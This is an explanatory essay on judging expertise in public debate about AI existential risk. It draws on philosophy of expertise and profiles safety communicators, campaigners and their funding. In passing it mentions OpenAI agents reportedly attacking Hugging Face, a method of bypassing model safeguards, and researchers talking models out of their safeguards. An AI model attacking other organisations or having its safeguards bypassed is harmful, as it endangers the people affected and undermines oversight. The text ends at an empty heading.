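# Credentials, track records and expertise in public communication about AI safety

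## What makes someone an expert on risk from AI?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including the loss of human control over them. Part of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who discuss the subject often state a personal probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, half-jokingly called p(doom). These probabilities vary widely, even among people who have spent their careers on AI, so members of the public who want to know how worried to be have to decide whom to listen to.

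No licence or standard degree identifies experts on AI risk, whereas licensing largely settles who is qualified in medicine or structural engineering. The field's origins partly explain this. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment research (work on making AI act in accordance with human values) to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the theme in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Economists, security scholars and professional forecasters now also claim relevant expertise.

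Much of the work also never appears in a journal. Machine learning researchers post papers on preprint servers, which host work before any reviewer has approved it, and some safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum many of them use. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also has problems. Enough overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice. The lack of journal publication is therefore weak evidence against a paper on AI safety. The predictions that matter most, about systems far more capable than today's, also cannot yet be tested.

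### Being right, being competent and being believed

When people call somebody an expert, they may mean that the person is right, that the person is competent, or only that others believe the person. Someone can easily have one of these qualities without the others. A guesser can be right by luck, a competent forecaster will get a fair number of individual predictions wrong, and a confident fraud can persuade a large audience.

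In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes objective experts from reputational experts. An objective expert has many true beliefs about a field, more than the vast majority of people have, and can work out true answers to new questions in it. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an objective expert, correctly or not. Researchers who study audiences use the related term "source credibility" for how competent and trustworthy listeners believe a speaker to be, whether or not they are right.

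Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions from its secondary ones. For AI risk, the primary questions are whether advanced systems will escape human control and how likely catastrophe is. The secondary questions concern the existing evidence and arguments, and what leading researchers make of them. An expert in Goldman's strong sense knows a great deal about both, so someone who is largely wrong on the primary questions does not qualify, however well read. Researchers who think an AI takeover is nearly certain and researchers who think it is a fantasy therefore cannot all be experts in this sense, and nobody can yet show which of them are. People can currently demonstrate only the weaker expertise that Goldman also allows, a thorough command of the secondary questions, which is valuable but less than most listeners take "expert" to mean.

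### Doing the work and talking about it

Competence takes several forms, and the most influential scheme for sorting them came out of a political problem. Governments have to decide on matters such as the safety of beef or nuclear power before scientists agree, so officials must choose which experts to rely on. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) wanted to guide that choice without limiting it to people with certificates or opening it to everybody. Their criterion was specialist experience, whether certified or not.

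Collins and Evans's main example was Brian Wynne's study of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills. The local sheep farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they had long kept flocks near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, and they knew how sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on those hills. Collins and Evans judge that the farmers knew more in some respects than the government scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

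The farmers had contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to do its work. Collins and Evans knew it from their own trade, since a sociologist who studies physicists has to learn to discuss physics but hardly ever does any. In AI safety, Jacob Hilton has contributory expertise. He studied reinforcement learning (training by reward) at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and then came to run the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. A reporter who has covered such research for years and can ask researchers questions they find worth answering has interactional expertise.

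Collins told Physics World that there would be no science without interactional expertise, because managers and peer reviewers constantly make decisions in areas where they have no training. It is less certain that everyone who can do the work can also talk about it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Defending Expertise* reports Collins's view that all contributory experts are also interactional experts. *Expertise and Society*, a post on the philosophy site The Brains Blog, objects that how well a concert pianist speaks about music may have nothing to do with how well she plays. That objection has some force in public debate about AI, where most of the audience hears only what people say about the work.

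Collins and Evans also describe referred expertise, which comes from having worked in a neighbouring field and so knowing what such work involves. A computer scientist who built image-recognition systems and now manages a safety team would have it. They warn against stretching the idea, and hold that scientists outside their own specialism have nothing special to offer and belong with the general public. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls passing judgement outside one's specialism "epistemic trespassing".

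The scheme is hard to apply to AI because several kinds of contributory expertise are relevant. They include training large models, testing them for dangerous abilities, reasoning about how a system cleverer than its overseers would behave, and predicting what governments will do about it. A p(doom) draws on all of these, and no one works in all of them. Reviewing the book that followed the 2002 paper, a critic in American Scientist wrote that the typology makes sense when a single specialty has unquestioned relevance, but fits less well when many specialties contend.

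*Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) also deals with how outsiders judge experts. A reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), list three outward criteria and the people those criteria leave out.

- **Credentials.** A credential is a recognised body's certificate of competence or achievement, such as a degree, a post or a prize. Selection by credentials shuts out experts who have none, like the farmers. Treating credentials as necessary, or nearly so, for being heard is credentialism.
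- **Track record.** This is a person's past claims or work, checked against what happened. It shuts out people who are new to the public debate, and it gives little help in new fields.
- **Experience.** The notes call this the best of the criteria, though no guarantee of competence.

The 2002 paper's reason for that last caution is that a person can have huge experience of drawing up astrological charts. A sceptic would say something similar about two decades spent thinking about machines that do not exist yet. A defender would reply that the machines have been getting closer and that somebody had to start early. Experience alone cannot settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what those two decades gave someone experience of.

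### What a layperson has to go on

In Goldman's novice and two experts problem, a layperson hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no opinion in the field that she would rely on, and must decide which of them to trust more. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

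Outsiders have difficulty judging experts by their arguments, because experts build these largely from what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot assess. An outsider can still notice if one speaker answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal. That is some evidence that the first speaker knows the subject better, though a well-coached debater could give the same impression. Arguments about AI risk can also seem easier to judge than they are, because the best-known ones use everyday words such as "goal" and "deceive". A listener who understands every sentence may feel able to judge the case, but whether those words fit a neural network is a technical question.

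Counting the experts on each side works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, under which a listener multiplies the odds on a hypothesis *H* by a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if *H* is true, divided by how probable it is if *H* is false. Let *X* stand for "the first expert believes *H*" and *Y* for "the second expert believes *H*". Learning both gives

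$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the strength of the evidence from the first expert alone. If the second expert copies the first in everything, the numerator and denominator of the right-hand fraction both equal 1, and she adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 if she follows him with probability 0.8 whether *H* is true or false. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert is four times as likely to believe *H* when it is true as when it is false. Learning that one of them believes *H* moves a listener from even odds to 80%. A second, fully independent expert who agrees raises that to about 94%, but one who merely reflects the first leaves it at 80%.

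David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), rejects the principle behind this. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the supporting examples are unconvincing. But Goldman does not require full independence. He accepts that a colleague's agreement adds weight if the colleague has checked someone's reasons for flaws and would have disagreed on finding one. The weight of agreement among AI safety researchers therefore depends on how readily they would catch one another's mistakes. Transformer describes a community that shares funders, offices and often homes, and reports that since January 2024 a single philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.) A hundred signatures from such a community, or from the staff of one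 company, carry more weight than one signature but much less than a hundred independent ones.

Credentials are a form of appraisal by third parties, which Goldman treats as indirect agreement, because certifiers approve people who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers consider basic. In AI risk, the certifier has often vouched for something else, such as skill at machine learning, or belongs to the group whose expertise is in question. The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, is an example of the second problem. It admits people who have won "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough for admission.

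A speaker's interests are among the easier things for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But evidence of bias helps an outsider choose between two speakers only when one has much more at stake than the other, and nearly everyone in AI has something at stake. An insider, meaning a current or former employee of a company that develops leading AI models, may hold equity in the company, and a safety nonprofit raises its money from donors who already fear catastrophe.

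Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. His example is a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone can now work out whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. A prediction of human extinction never becomes checkable in a useful way. If it comes true, nobody will be left to credit the forecaster, and each year without extinction is consistent with both "never" and "not yet". Predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date can be checked, and enough of them allow a test of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

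### Is AI risk a cognitive island?

Goldman hoped that a few experts with verified track records could give people reason to trust many others, through the students those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, considers fields where outsiders have no verified records to start from. He calls a field a cognitive island if only people who already have expertise in it can recognise that expertise in others. This happens when the field has no test of expertise whose result an outsider can read, and no link to another field that has one. Axe-throwing is not an island, because anyone can ask a supposed expert to hit a target. Particle physics has no such test, but it is not an island either, because nuclear engineers depend on it and everyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen thinks the most likely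 real islands are morality and aesthetics.

Experts can still be useful on an island. Someone with a partial grasp of the subject can notice that an adviser keeps producing better arguments than her own, and can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more. But an island lacks what Nguyen calls a public license, a way of evaluating experts that all sides accept, because people with different starting views will pick different experts. It also lacks a safeguard for people whose judgement is badly off, since they will use that judgement to choose advisers, who will then confirm it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without anyone being lazy or malicious.

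Outsiders can check some kinds of expertise in AI safety. A researcher who claims that she can talk a model out of its safeguards can do it in front of an audience. Outsiders can also judge AI engineering as a whole, since hundreds of millions of people can see that the products work. But a good chatbot is very weak evidence for its builder's views on extinction, whether cheerful or gloomy, because nobody needs a correct theory of existential risk to build a chatbot that sells. A running nuclear reactor, by contrast, is evidence for the physics behind it, because its designers need that physics to be right. The methods that make present models follow instructions are a partial exception, because some of them came out of safety research and visibly work. How far they will hold for much more capable systems is disputed.

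So the central question is close to being a cognitive island. Nguyen calls such areas cognitive swamps and suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example. Outsiders could check it in principle, but this was so difficult that for a time it worked much like an island. AI risk seems to be a swamp of this kind. Outsiders can check more of it each year as predictions fall due, but governments have to act before they can check all of it.

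Both camps show signs of picking their own experts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment research as "very fringe". In 2023 he had listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

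## How do people without a research record come to advise the public on AI risk?

Researchers who preferred to talk to colleagues left public communication to others, many of whom had trained in different fields. They include a former professional card player, an evolutionary biologist, several software engineers and a video-maker who came from the part of TikTok that discusses books. They gained an audience by arguing at length, interviewing people, campaigning or making videos. Outsiders have much more evidence for judging some of them than others.

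### Long argument and an institute of one's own

Eliezer Yudkowsky never attended high school or college. He was about 20 when he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at a time when hardly any university researchers worked on AI risk. Between 2006 and 2009 he published hundreds of blog essays on reasoning and AI, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, where readers could argue about them. Some of those readers became researchers or donors.

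People who found their own institute get a job title, a salary and colleagues without needing an outside committee's approval. Yudkowsky's post at MIRI, which he co-founded, is therefore weaker evidence of expertise than a university chair would be, though it does show that donors have found him convincing for 25 years.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, came to AI risk by reading about it. He has a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics from George Washington University and worked as a software engineer at Google before joining MIRI in 2014.

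Soares and Yudkowsky do have a research record. Soares was the lead author and Yudkowsky a co-author of *Corrigibility* (2015), a much-discussed paper on how to design an AI that would let its operators correct it or shut it down. Soares also wrote a paper on decision theory with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, which *The Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. Neither has a record of training leading models, and most of their writing never appeared in a journal. If anyone can claim contributory expertise in reasoning about systems cleverer than their overseers, they can, but not in building such systems.

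Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took the argument to a general audience. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book directly persuaded the US congressman Greg Casar. Mowshowitz also quotes Soares's account of a meeting in Washington in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned. Soares says he had arranged to see one representative, but about six came through the open door of the conference room, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

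This is Soares's own account. It describes demand for his advice, which rose because of events that other people had caused. A sympathiser would reply that he had warned of such events for years, when few politicians would see him. That argument relies on his track record, so its strength depends on how specific his warnings were.

### Commentary, interviews and debate

Mowshowitz played the card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally, then worked as a trader and ran a medical research start-up. He has a mathematics degree from Columbia. He now writes a newsletter that tries to cover everything that happens in AI each week. *AI #156 Part 2* (2026), the second part of one week's issue, has 16 sections, including ones on a universal method of bypassing models' safeguards, new proposals for regulation, and a paper by Nick Bostrom that he calls "highly disappointing".

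Commentary on this scale gives outsiders something to check. Mowshowitz quotes his sources at length and dates his judgements, so readers can compare his summaries with the originals and check his judgements against later events. His verdict on Bostrom also bears on Goldman's question about independence, since a commentator who attacks a founder of his own field is not simply repeating its views. But few readers will check hundreds of pages a month, and those who rely on him to follow AI at all also rely on him to choose what they read.

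Liron Shapira runs *Doom Debates*, a YouTube show and podcast. His page, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, describes him as a start-up founder and software engineer who has been reading Yudkowsky for 20 years. In Collins and Evans's scheme, reading alone gives only "primary source knowledge", while "interactional expertise" requires long conversations with the people who do the work. Since 2024 Shapira has had many such conversations in public. His guests have included Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Daniel Holz, who chairs the organisation behind the Doomsday Clock.

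A debate show is close to the situation Goldman describes, in which an outsider watches two speakers and notices who can answer objections. But the host, Shapira, has an advantage because he has rehearsed the subject for years and chooses his opponents. He also doesn't claim to be neutral. He says the show exists to lower p(doom), and that he wants everyone to be expected to hold a thoughtful position on extinction, ideally one that puts the chance at 1% or more. A Nobel laureate who agrees to appear on the show has agreed to argue with Shapira, and this doesn't imply an endorsement of him.

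Shapira publishes his finances in unusual detail. His show is accurately described as "almost 100% viewer-supported", but one viewer gave $150,000 of the more than $200,000 that viewers have given. He takes no income from the show and spends about $150,000 a year on production, mostly on a producer who used to run social media growth at ControlAI, a campaign group.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse took a less common path. Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, introduces her as a humanities graduate who discovered AI risk in 2023 through the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. She spent a year as digital communications officer at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Most people would regard the institute's name as her best credential, but she left so that she could write without restrictions.

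### Campaigning

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. The protest group wants to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. Holly Elmore, who founded its US branch, has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology. Her training covers data and scientific method, but not neural networks.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit founded and run by Andrea Miotti, tries to influence politicians as well as the public. In September 2026, bills to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) were proposed in the U.K. and the U.S., the American one by Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. TIME said ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026), a hostile newsletter article, quotes the TIME passage. Ji first claimed that ControlAI had drafted both bills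 and later printed a correction. Even by the corrected account, a campaign group with no standing as a research body supplied the text of a national bill.

For most of the field's history, its leaders did not want public campaigns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of private work with executives and policymakers, partly from fear that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, because Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of superintelligence helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. By 2024 opinion had begun to change. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the community's big mistakes, "being too insular" was among the main complaints.

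Campaigners can also appeal to the public and politicians without claiming expertise. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, urges people who don't work in AI to post about it, tell their friends and visit their elected representatives. It argues that insiders cannot do this alone, because there are too few of them and the aim is to show what ordinary people think. A constituent can tell her congressman with authority that she is frightened, even if she knows little about neural networks. But the organisation's guide also gives her technical points to raise, such as how fast the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling. If she repeats that figure, she is vouching for a claim she probably hasn't checked.

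### Creators recruited from other subjects

The most recent approach is to recruit people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an event in Berkeley where about a dozen creators, used to covering romance novels, climate change and tech tips, took advice on explaining how rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. The event marked the end of the first Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme during which 60% of a fellow's content had to concern AI's impact on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe.

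Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started Frame, a fellowship for AI safety communicators. Mox, one of the organisations behind it, initially proposed a three-month programme for twenty fellows. The programme that ran in San Francisco from January to March 2026 had 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, according to a founder's report, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The applicants included viral TikTok creators and people with backgrounds in law, journalism and defence. The call for applications, *The Frame Fellowship*, promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. One successful applicant still appealed for donations on the charitable fundraising site Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and basic living costs.

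Fellows learned from people already known for AI safety videos, including Shapira. ControlAI was a partner. The second cohort ran for ten weeks from 7 September 2026. For this cohort, the organisers wrote in *Meet the fellows* that they looked for communication ability, passion for content, "strong backgrounds/expertise" and past engagement with AI safety, and wanted to produce "credible communicators". Singh says the fellows included filmmakers with Oscar and BAFTA recognition, former journalists, and safety researchers who had turned to video.

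Filmmaking honours and a large following are evidence of skill in holding attention. Viewers who have trusted someone for years on books or physics will probably extend some of that trust to AI, and recruiters count on this. Eight weeks among researchers might give a quick learner some interactional expertise. It is unlikely to teach them enough to notice when their mentors are wrong, particularly as several of the mentors and partner groups already work together and share a view of the danger.

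In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the team behind a YouTube film says it wanted to find out whether it could write its own stories instead of depending on ones experts had already written. It also wanted people it trusted to find the arguments serious enough to share. Their judgment is a real check on quality, but how well it works depends on how well the team chooses those people.

At least one of Frame's fellows has campaigned as well as explained. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a report by Frame's founder, lists among Frame's successes a protest of more than 200 people that Michael Trazzi organised outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. According to the founder's report, Trazzi's video on a vetoed Californian AI bill is now required material in a Berkeley policy course.

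Other groups pay for content without running a school. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a digital media accelerator in 2025. The institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had funded 30 projects, and the accelerator's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsors established channels because they reach far more people than its own channel does. According to the newspaper, all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 together drew just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million.

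Promoters say that this attention is cheap. A team led by Singh asked for $55,000 on Manifund to pay for about 275 videos by 100 creators. It projected 11 to 14 million views, or $3.90 to $5 per thousand, compared with $10 to $30 for conventional advertising. Mox estimates that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewing. The two estimates probably describe different mixtures of short clips and long films. If both held for the same videos, the average view would last about half a minute, which is barely long enough to convey a worry and too short to make an argument.

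Shapira's accounts give a rough check on the second estimate. He reports over 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing a month. If that rate holds, his $150,000 buys at least 14.4 million minutes a year, or about 96 minutes per dollar, leaving out podcast listeners and the value of his unpaid time. Mox's figure therefore looks plausible for long conversations with a loyal audience, though none of these numbers measures how much viewers learn.

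The creators' own accounts suggest they know some things the researchers don't. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow born in Kenya who lived most of her adult life in London, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her TikTok audience is about 70% women and that she covers AI mainly through work and jobs. She thought these viewers might otherwise hear nothing from AI safety circles. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who addressed the fellows, said it took him some time to learn how to talk to people outside those circles, and he practised on strangers in bars and Ubers.

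### What changes when someone pays

Sponsorship became a subject of dispute in September 2026, when Sabine Hossenfelder made a video about a sponsorship she had refused. Hossenfelder trained as a physicist and has a very large YouTube following, and critics had already questioned how far outside physics she ranges. The McGill Office for Science and Society, in *Sabine Hossenfelder Asks If Science Is Dying. It's Not*, treats her as an example of how science communication "lacks guardrails". Her refusal doesn't make her a better judge of AI or show that creators who accepted money said anything they didn't believe.

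Refusals matter when people judge a view by how many creators express it, because viewers see the videos from creators who accepted sponsorship and seldom hear about those who declined. Ten sponsored videos that agree may come from the ten creators, out of a much larger number approached, who were already inclined to agree.

Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, accepted money from ControlAI. He defended his approach to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views and pointing to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with critics of AI hype and an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said he personally leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". One of the most watched warnings that ControlAI has paid for therefore came from a channel whose presenter doubts that AI would kill people, and viewers would have been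 wrong to take his involvement as a science educator's endorsement of the extinction argument.

Other critics think the whole message serves the industry. The blogger at fromjason attacked Green's videos, arguing that talk of extinction is a strategy to win regulation that kills open-source AI and leaves the technology with a few billionaires. The movement's funding is some evidence for this suspicion, because two of its most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies that companies that wanted to spread such fears would not discourage their own employees from talking about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm to help the companies, but he also saw a real risk that many in the movement would be "too cozy" with them. His account seems the most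 likely. Financial ties can make people gentler with a company even if their beliefs about extinction came from elsewhere, and in many cases those beliefs are older than the company.

The industry's side also pays creators. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. WIRED later investigated its influencer campaign. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, lifestyle creators in the first phase praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. In the second phase, creators received suggested scripts about the threat from China to deliver while cooking or looking after children. Some creators declined because they did not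 want to turn lifestyle content into political messaging.

The rate for a TikTok video in a pro-AI social media campaign was $5,000, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language report on WIRED's findings. The Manifund appeal for safety videos works out at $200 per video. A $5,000 video would need a million views to match the highest cost per view projected in that appeal. One of the posts WIRED found, by an Instagram creator with 1.4 million followers, carried an advertising label that did not name the client. It was later edited to mention Build American AI. Leading the Future counts some OpenAI and Palantir executives among its supporters, but both companies denied funding the campaign.

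A larger set of payments seems to have gone undisclosed. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), Philip Dowdell traced posts on X by more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to promote largely pro-industry articles, some of them attacks on "AI doomers". He identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns from tracking addresses hidden in their shortened links. The addresses pointed to Urban Legend, an influencer-marketing firm, which declined to comment. Only three of the promoted articles were cautionary about AI.

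Dowdell's evidence is circumstantial, but several pieces of it agree. Some links listed Urban Legend as the traffic source, and old code from the firm's web app contained terms under which it pays creators for each click or sign-up. Model Republic is not neutral, since it is connected to The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, but it has published the underlying data so readers can check its claims. The Midas Project also employs Leighton Woodhouse, who opens *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* by telling readers that he works there and that his job is to make YouTube videos.

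Woodhouse's sentence is easy for him to include and lets a viewer apply Goldman's test of interests at once. A label that reads only "ad" is much less useful, because the viewer cannot tell what the client wants. Some arrangements are also harder to disclose than others. A sponsor's name can go at the start of a sponsored episode, but a fellowship pays for a creator's time and travel and helps her make friends, and its influence may last well after the final week. A viewer who sees a former fellow's video a year later has no particular reason to ask who introduced the fellow to the subject.

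Sponsors differ in how much they control what creators say, regardless of whether the sponsorship is disclosed. Frame's 60% rule sets the subject but leaves the conclusion open, at least formally. Build American AI went much further by suggesting a script. In the version The Insider quotes, the creator says that she has just found out how hard China is trying to overtake the United States, and that she worries about her children's personal data. Naming the sponsor would not fix this, because she may never have made the discovery she describes. Paying creators per click affects content differently, by rewarding whatever gets clicks.

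A funder can leave creators free to say what they like and still get the message it wants by choosing people who already believe it. Having several funders reduces this problem a little, but doesn't solve it if they share the same outlook. A writing fellowship that had depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, told donors on Manifund that it wanted other contributors so that its fellows wouldn't have to worry about being too closely tied to one organisation or perspective.

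### The AIDS activists' example

People without credentials have gained influence in a technical field before. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) describes how American AIDS activists won a say in the design of clinical trials in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Few of the leading activists had scientific training, but they gained seats on the committees that oversaw federally funded trials, and some researchers came to treat them as colleagues.

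1. They learned the language and culture of medical science, by reading trial protocols, attending conferences and getting sympathetic professionals to teach them.
2. They presented themselves as the legitimate, organised voice of people with AIDS or HIV.
3. They joined arguments about method to arguments about morality. Opening trials to women and minorities, for instance, was fairer, and it also gave results that applied to more patients.
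4. They took sides in disputes that scientists were already having. Some researchers wanted "clean" trials with uniform patients, and others wanted trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. The activists gave the second group political support and borrowed its scientific standing.

AI campaigners do most of these things. Yudkowsky and Soares learned the language and also invented a fair amount of it. Campaigners combine methodological and moral arguments when they argue that nobody can yet verify that a superintelligent system would be safe, and that a company has no right to run the experiment on people who never agreed to it. They also side with some scientists against others, as Hastings-Woodhouse in effect did when Hinton's warnings drew her to the issue.

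The second tactic transfers badly to AI risk. People with AIDS were an identifiable group, and researchers needed them as trial volunteers. Patients who distrusted a trial could spoil its results by dropping out or sharing their pills. AI companies need customers and electricity, but not the cooperation of people who fear extinction. It is also unclear whom those people represent. Everyone has an interest in survival, but the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI.

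Like the Cumbrian farmers, the activists also had knowledge that the experts lacked. They knew how patients lived, which side effects they would put up with, and why they broke trial rules. Nobody has comparable experience of losing control to a superintelligence, but the comparison is much closer for harms that are already happening. Of the people described here, a Frame fellow called Veronica is perhaps the most like Epstein's activists. Her videos are not about extinction but about AI psychosis, the delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, hundreds of sufferers have written to her, she is turning their messages into a research dataset, and three universities have approached her.

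Trials also tested the activists' proposals. If a looser design had produced useless data, statisticians would have found out within a few years, and the activists would have lost their allies. Proposals to pause AI have no test that both sides accept, so a campaigner who is badly wrong could keep an audience for a long time, as could a critic who wrongly dismisses the danger.

AI safety also developed in a different order from the AIDS movement, which began with a constituency of dying people who then learned the science. In AI safety, a small circle worked out the theory first and is now looking for a constituency, partly through sponsored videos.

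## What does an academic credential show about a person's judgement of AI risk?

A doctorate or a major prize is some evidence about its holder, but how much it shows about that person's judgement of AI risk depends on what they had to do to get it. Critics often treat the lack of an academic record in the field as reason enough to ignore someone who warns the public about AI.

### The case for asking about credentials

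A doctoral student works for years under supervision and then faces examiners who know the subject and can fail her. An author who submits a paper to a good journal or conference faces reviewers who can reject it. The reviewers are usually anonymous, so they can be harsh without risking a friendship or a grant. Comments under a blog post are a weaker test, even when the commenters are clever, because commenters can't stop publication and an author who is losing the argument can stop replying.

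Expert review also seems to pick out better work. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) found that among grants from the US National Institutes of Health, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. But citations measure what other scientists found useful, and researchers in a field that had gone wrong would still cite each other's mistaken work.

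Credentials are also quick to check. A journalist or a congressional aide hears from many strangers and can look up a doctorate in a minute, while finding out whether a stranger reasons well can take weeks. Most people already rely on credentials elsewhere, as when they see a doctor about a lump rather than asking the cleverest person they know. An unqualified person may still be right about AI, but most people with a grand theory and no training are wrong, and anyone choosing whom to listen to has to take that into account.

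People in the AI safety community have argued about this for years on their own web forums, and some who take extinction seriously firmly support conventional review. They distinguish investigating a claim from accepting it. They say a researcher who finds an alarming argument on a blog should look into it, because it would matter enormously if true, but a president shouldn't base policy on it until qualified people outside the author's circle have tried to refute it. On this view, requiring review would not have stopped the field from developing, because researchers could have kept turning blog arguments into papers. Some did, and in 2022 the reviewed journal *AI Magazine* published an argument that sufficiently advanced systems trained by reward would, under certain assumptions, probably cause a catastrophe. That makes it harder to claim that ordinary reviewers cannot follow such arguments.

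### The case against requiring them

Opponents reply that a credential often certifies a different skill. Someone can complete a six-year machine learning doctorate without ever studying loss of control. She will learn, for example, how an algorithm should divide its attempts among options with unknown payoffs. It isn't obvious that this helps her judge whether a very capable system would resist being switched off, and anyone who thinks it does should explain why.

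Doctors also get feedback that many academics don't, because some of a doctor's mistakes show up in patients. If a professor's forecast about the next thirty years is wrong, that may not become clear until after the professor retires. Even review by the right specialists can miss errors. In psychology, many findings by well-qualified researchers did not hold up when other teams repeated the experiments.

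A strict rule would also exclude people who have mastered the arguments without earning a credential. Opponents of credentialism say it is better to decide whom to trust by working out whether what they say is correct. That is the right method for anyone who can do it, but most listeners can't because, as Goldman argued, outsiders have no means of checking the important claims.

A defender of credentials in these debates suggested the more practical approach of also reading a writer's critics and seeing how the writer responds to them. Goldman's outsider does much the same when she notices which speaker can answer objections. Reading the critics takes an afternoon, which is longer than the minute it takes to check a credential but much shorter than the six years it can take to earn one.

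Another argument against credentials is that nobody, including professors, has relevant experience, because nobody has yet built an AI that matches people at everything. If so, the self-taught have no relevant experience either, so the argument could justify trusting professors less but not trusting anyone else more.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Some opponents of relying on credentials accept that a person without the time or skill to study a question should defer to qualified people. They rightly object to treating the lack of a degree as proof of ignorance. A credential is a good reason to listen to someone, but it shouldn't be a requirement. Nor can people decide what to believe just by deferring to qualified people when those people contradict one another, as the best-qualified people do on AI risk.

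### Three laureates and two answers

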